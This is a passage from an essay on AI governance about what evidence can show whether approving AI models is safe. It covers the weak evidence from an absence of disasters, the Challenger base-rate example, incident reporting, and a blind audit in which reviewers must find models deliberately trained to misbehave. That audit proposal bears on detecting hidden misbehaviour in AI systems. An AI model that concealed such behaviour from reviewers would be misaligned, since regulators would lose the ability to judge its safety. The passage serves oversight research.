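The public would also see ten years without a disaster if the true risk had been close to zero all along and the agency were useless. The agency would probably still take credit. A lack of disasters is therefore weak evidence for both sides.

Drug officials are biased toward caution because the victims of a bad drug are easier to identify than the victims of a delay. Officials approving AI models could have the opposite bias. Harm from a widely used drug usually appears within a few years, but a dangerous AI model might cause a catastrophe only once in a hundred releases, so most wrong approvals would appear correct.

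Casper and colleagues give the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which flew nine successful missions before it broke apart in 1986. Those successes encouraged engineers to discount warnings. But a vehicle that fails 28% of the time has about a 5% chance of nine straight successes, so nine flights could not show that it was safe. A developer that has released nine models without a catastrophe knows similarly little about whether the tenth is safe, and even less if the tenth is far more capable.

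The evidence on enforcement after harm also has gaps. Antitrust records mostly cover cases that an authority chose to bring, and omit mergers and deals that companies dropped for fear of a case. A lawsuit that fails for lack of evidence appears in the record as a loss for the victim, even if the company caused the harm.

Sometimes another country's experience shows what would have happened under a different decision, as West Germany's did with thalidomide. There may never be such a comparison for AI, because frontier models usually go on sale in most countries at about the same time and a catastrophe could cross borders. Near misses are a more promising source of evidence. Incident reports could test developers' estimates of risk, as the smoking batteries on the 787 tested Boeing's, but only if developers look for incidents and regulators record how many runs each developer searched. Otherwise,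 a company that searches carefully will look more dangerous than one that does not.

A regulator could also measure how well its reviewers perform by giving them 100 models, half of them deliberately trained to misbehave, without revealing which were which. In the earlier example of holding back a model to test it, waiting beat immediate release only if the test caught more than 69% of dangerous models. If the reviewers caught 35 of the 50 bad models, or 70%, their true rate could be from about 56% to 81%, so the regulator would need more models to know whether the reviews were worthwhile. The exercise would also cover only the kinds of misbehaviour that the regulator's staff had thought to plant.
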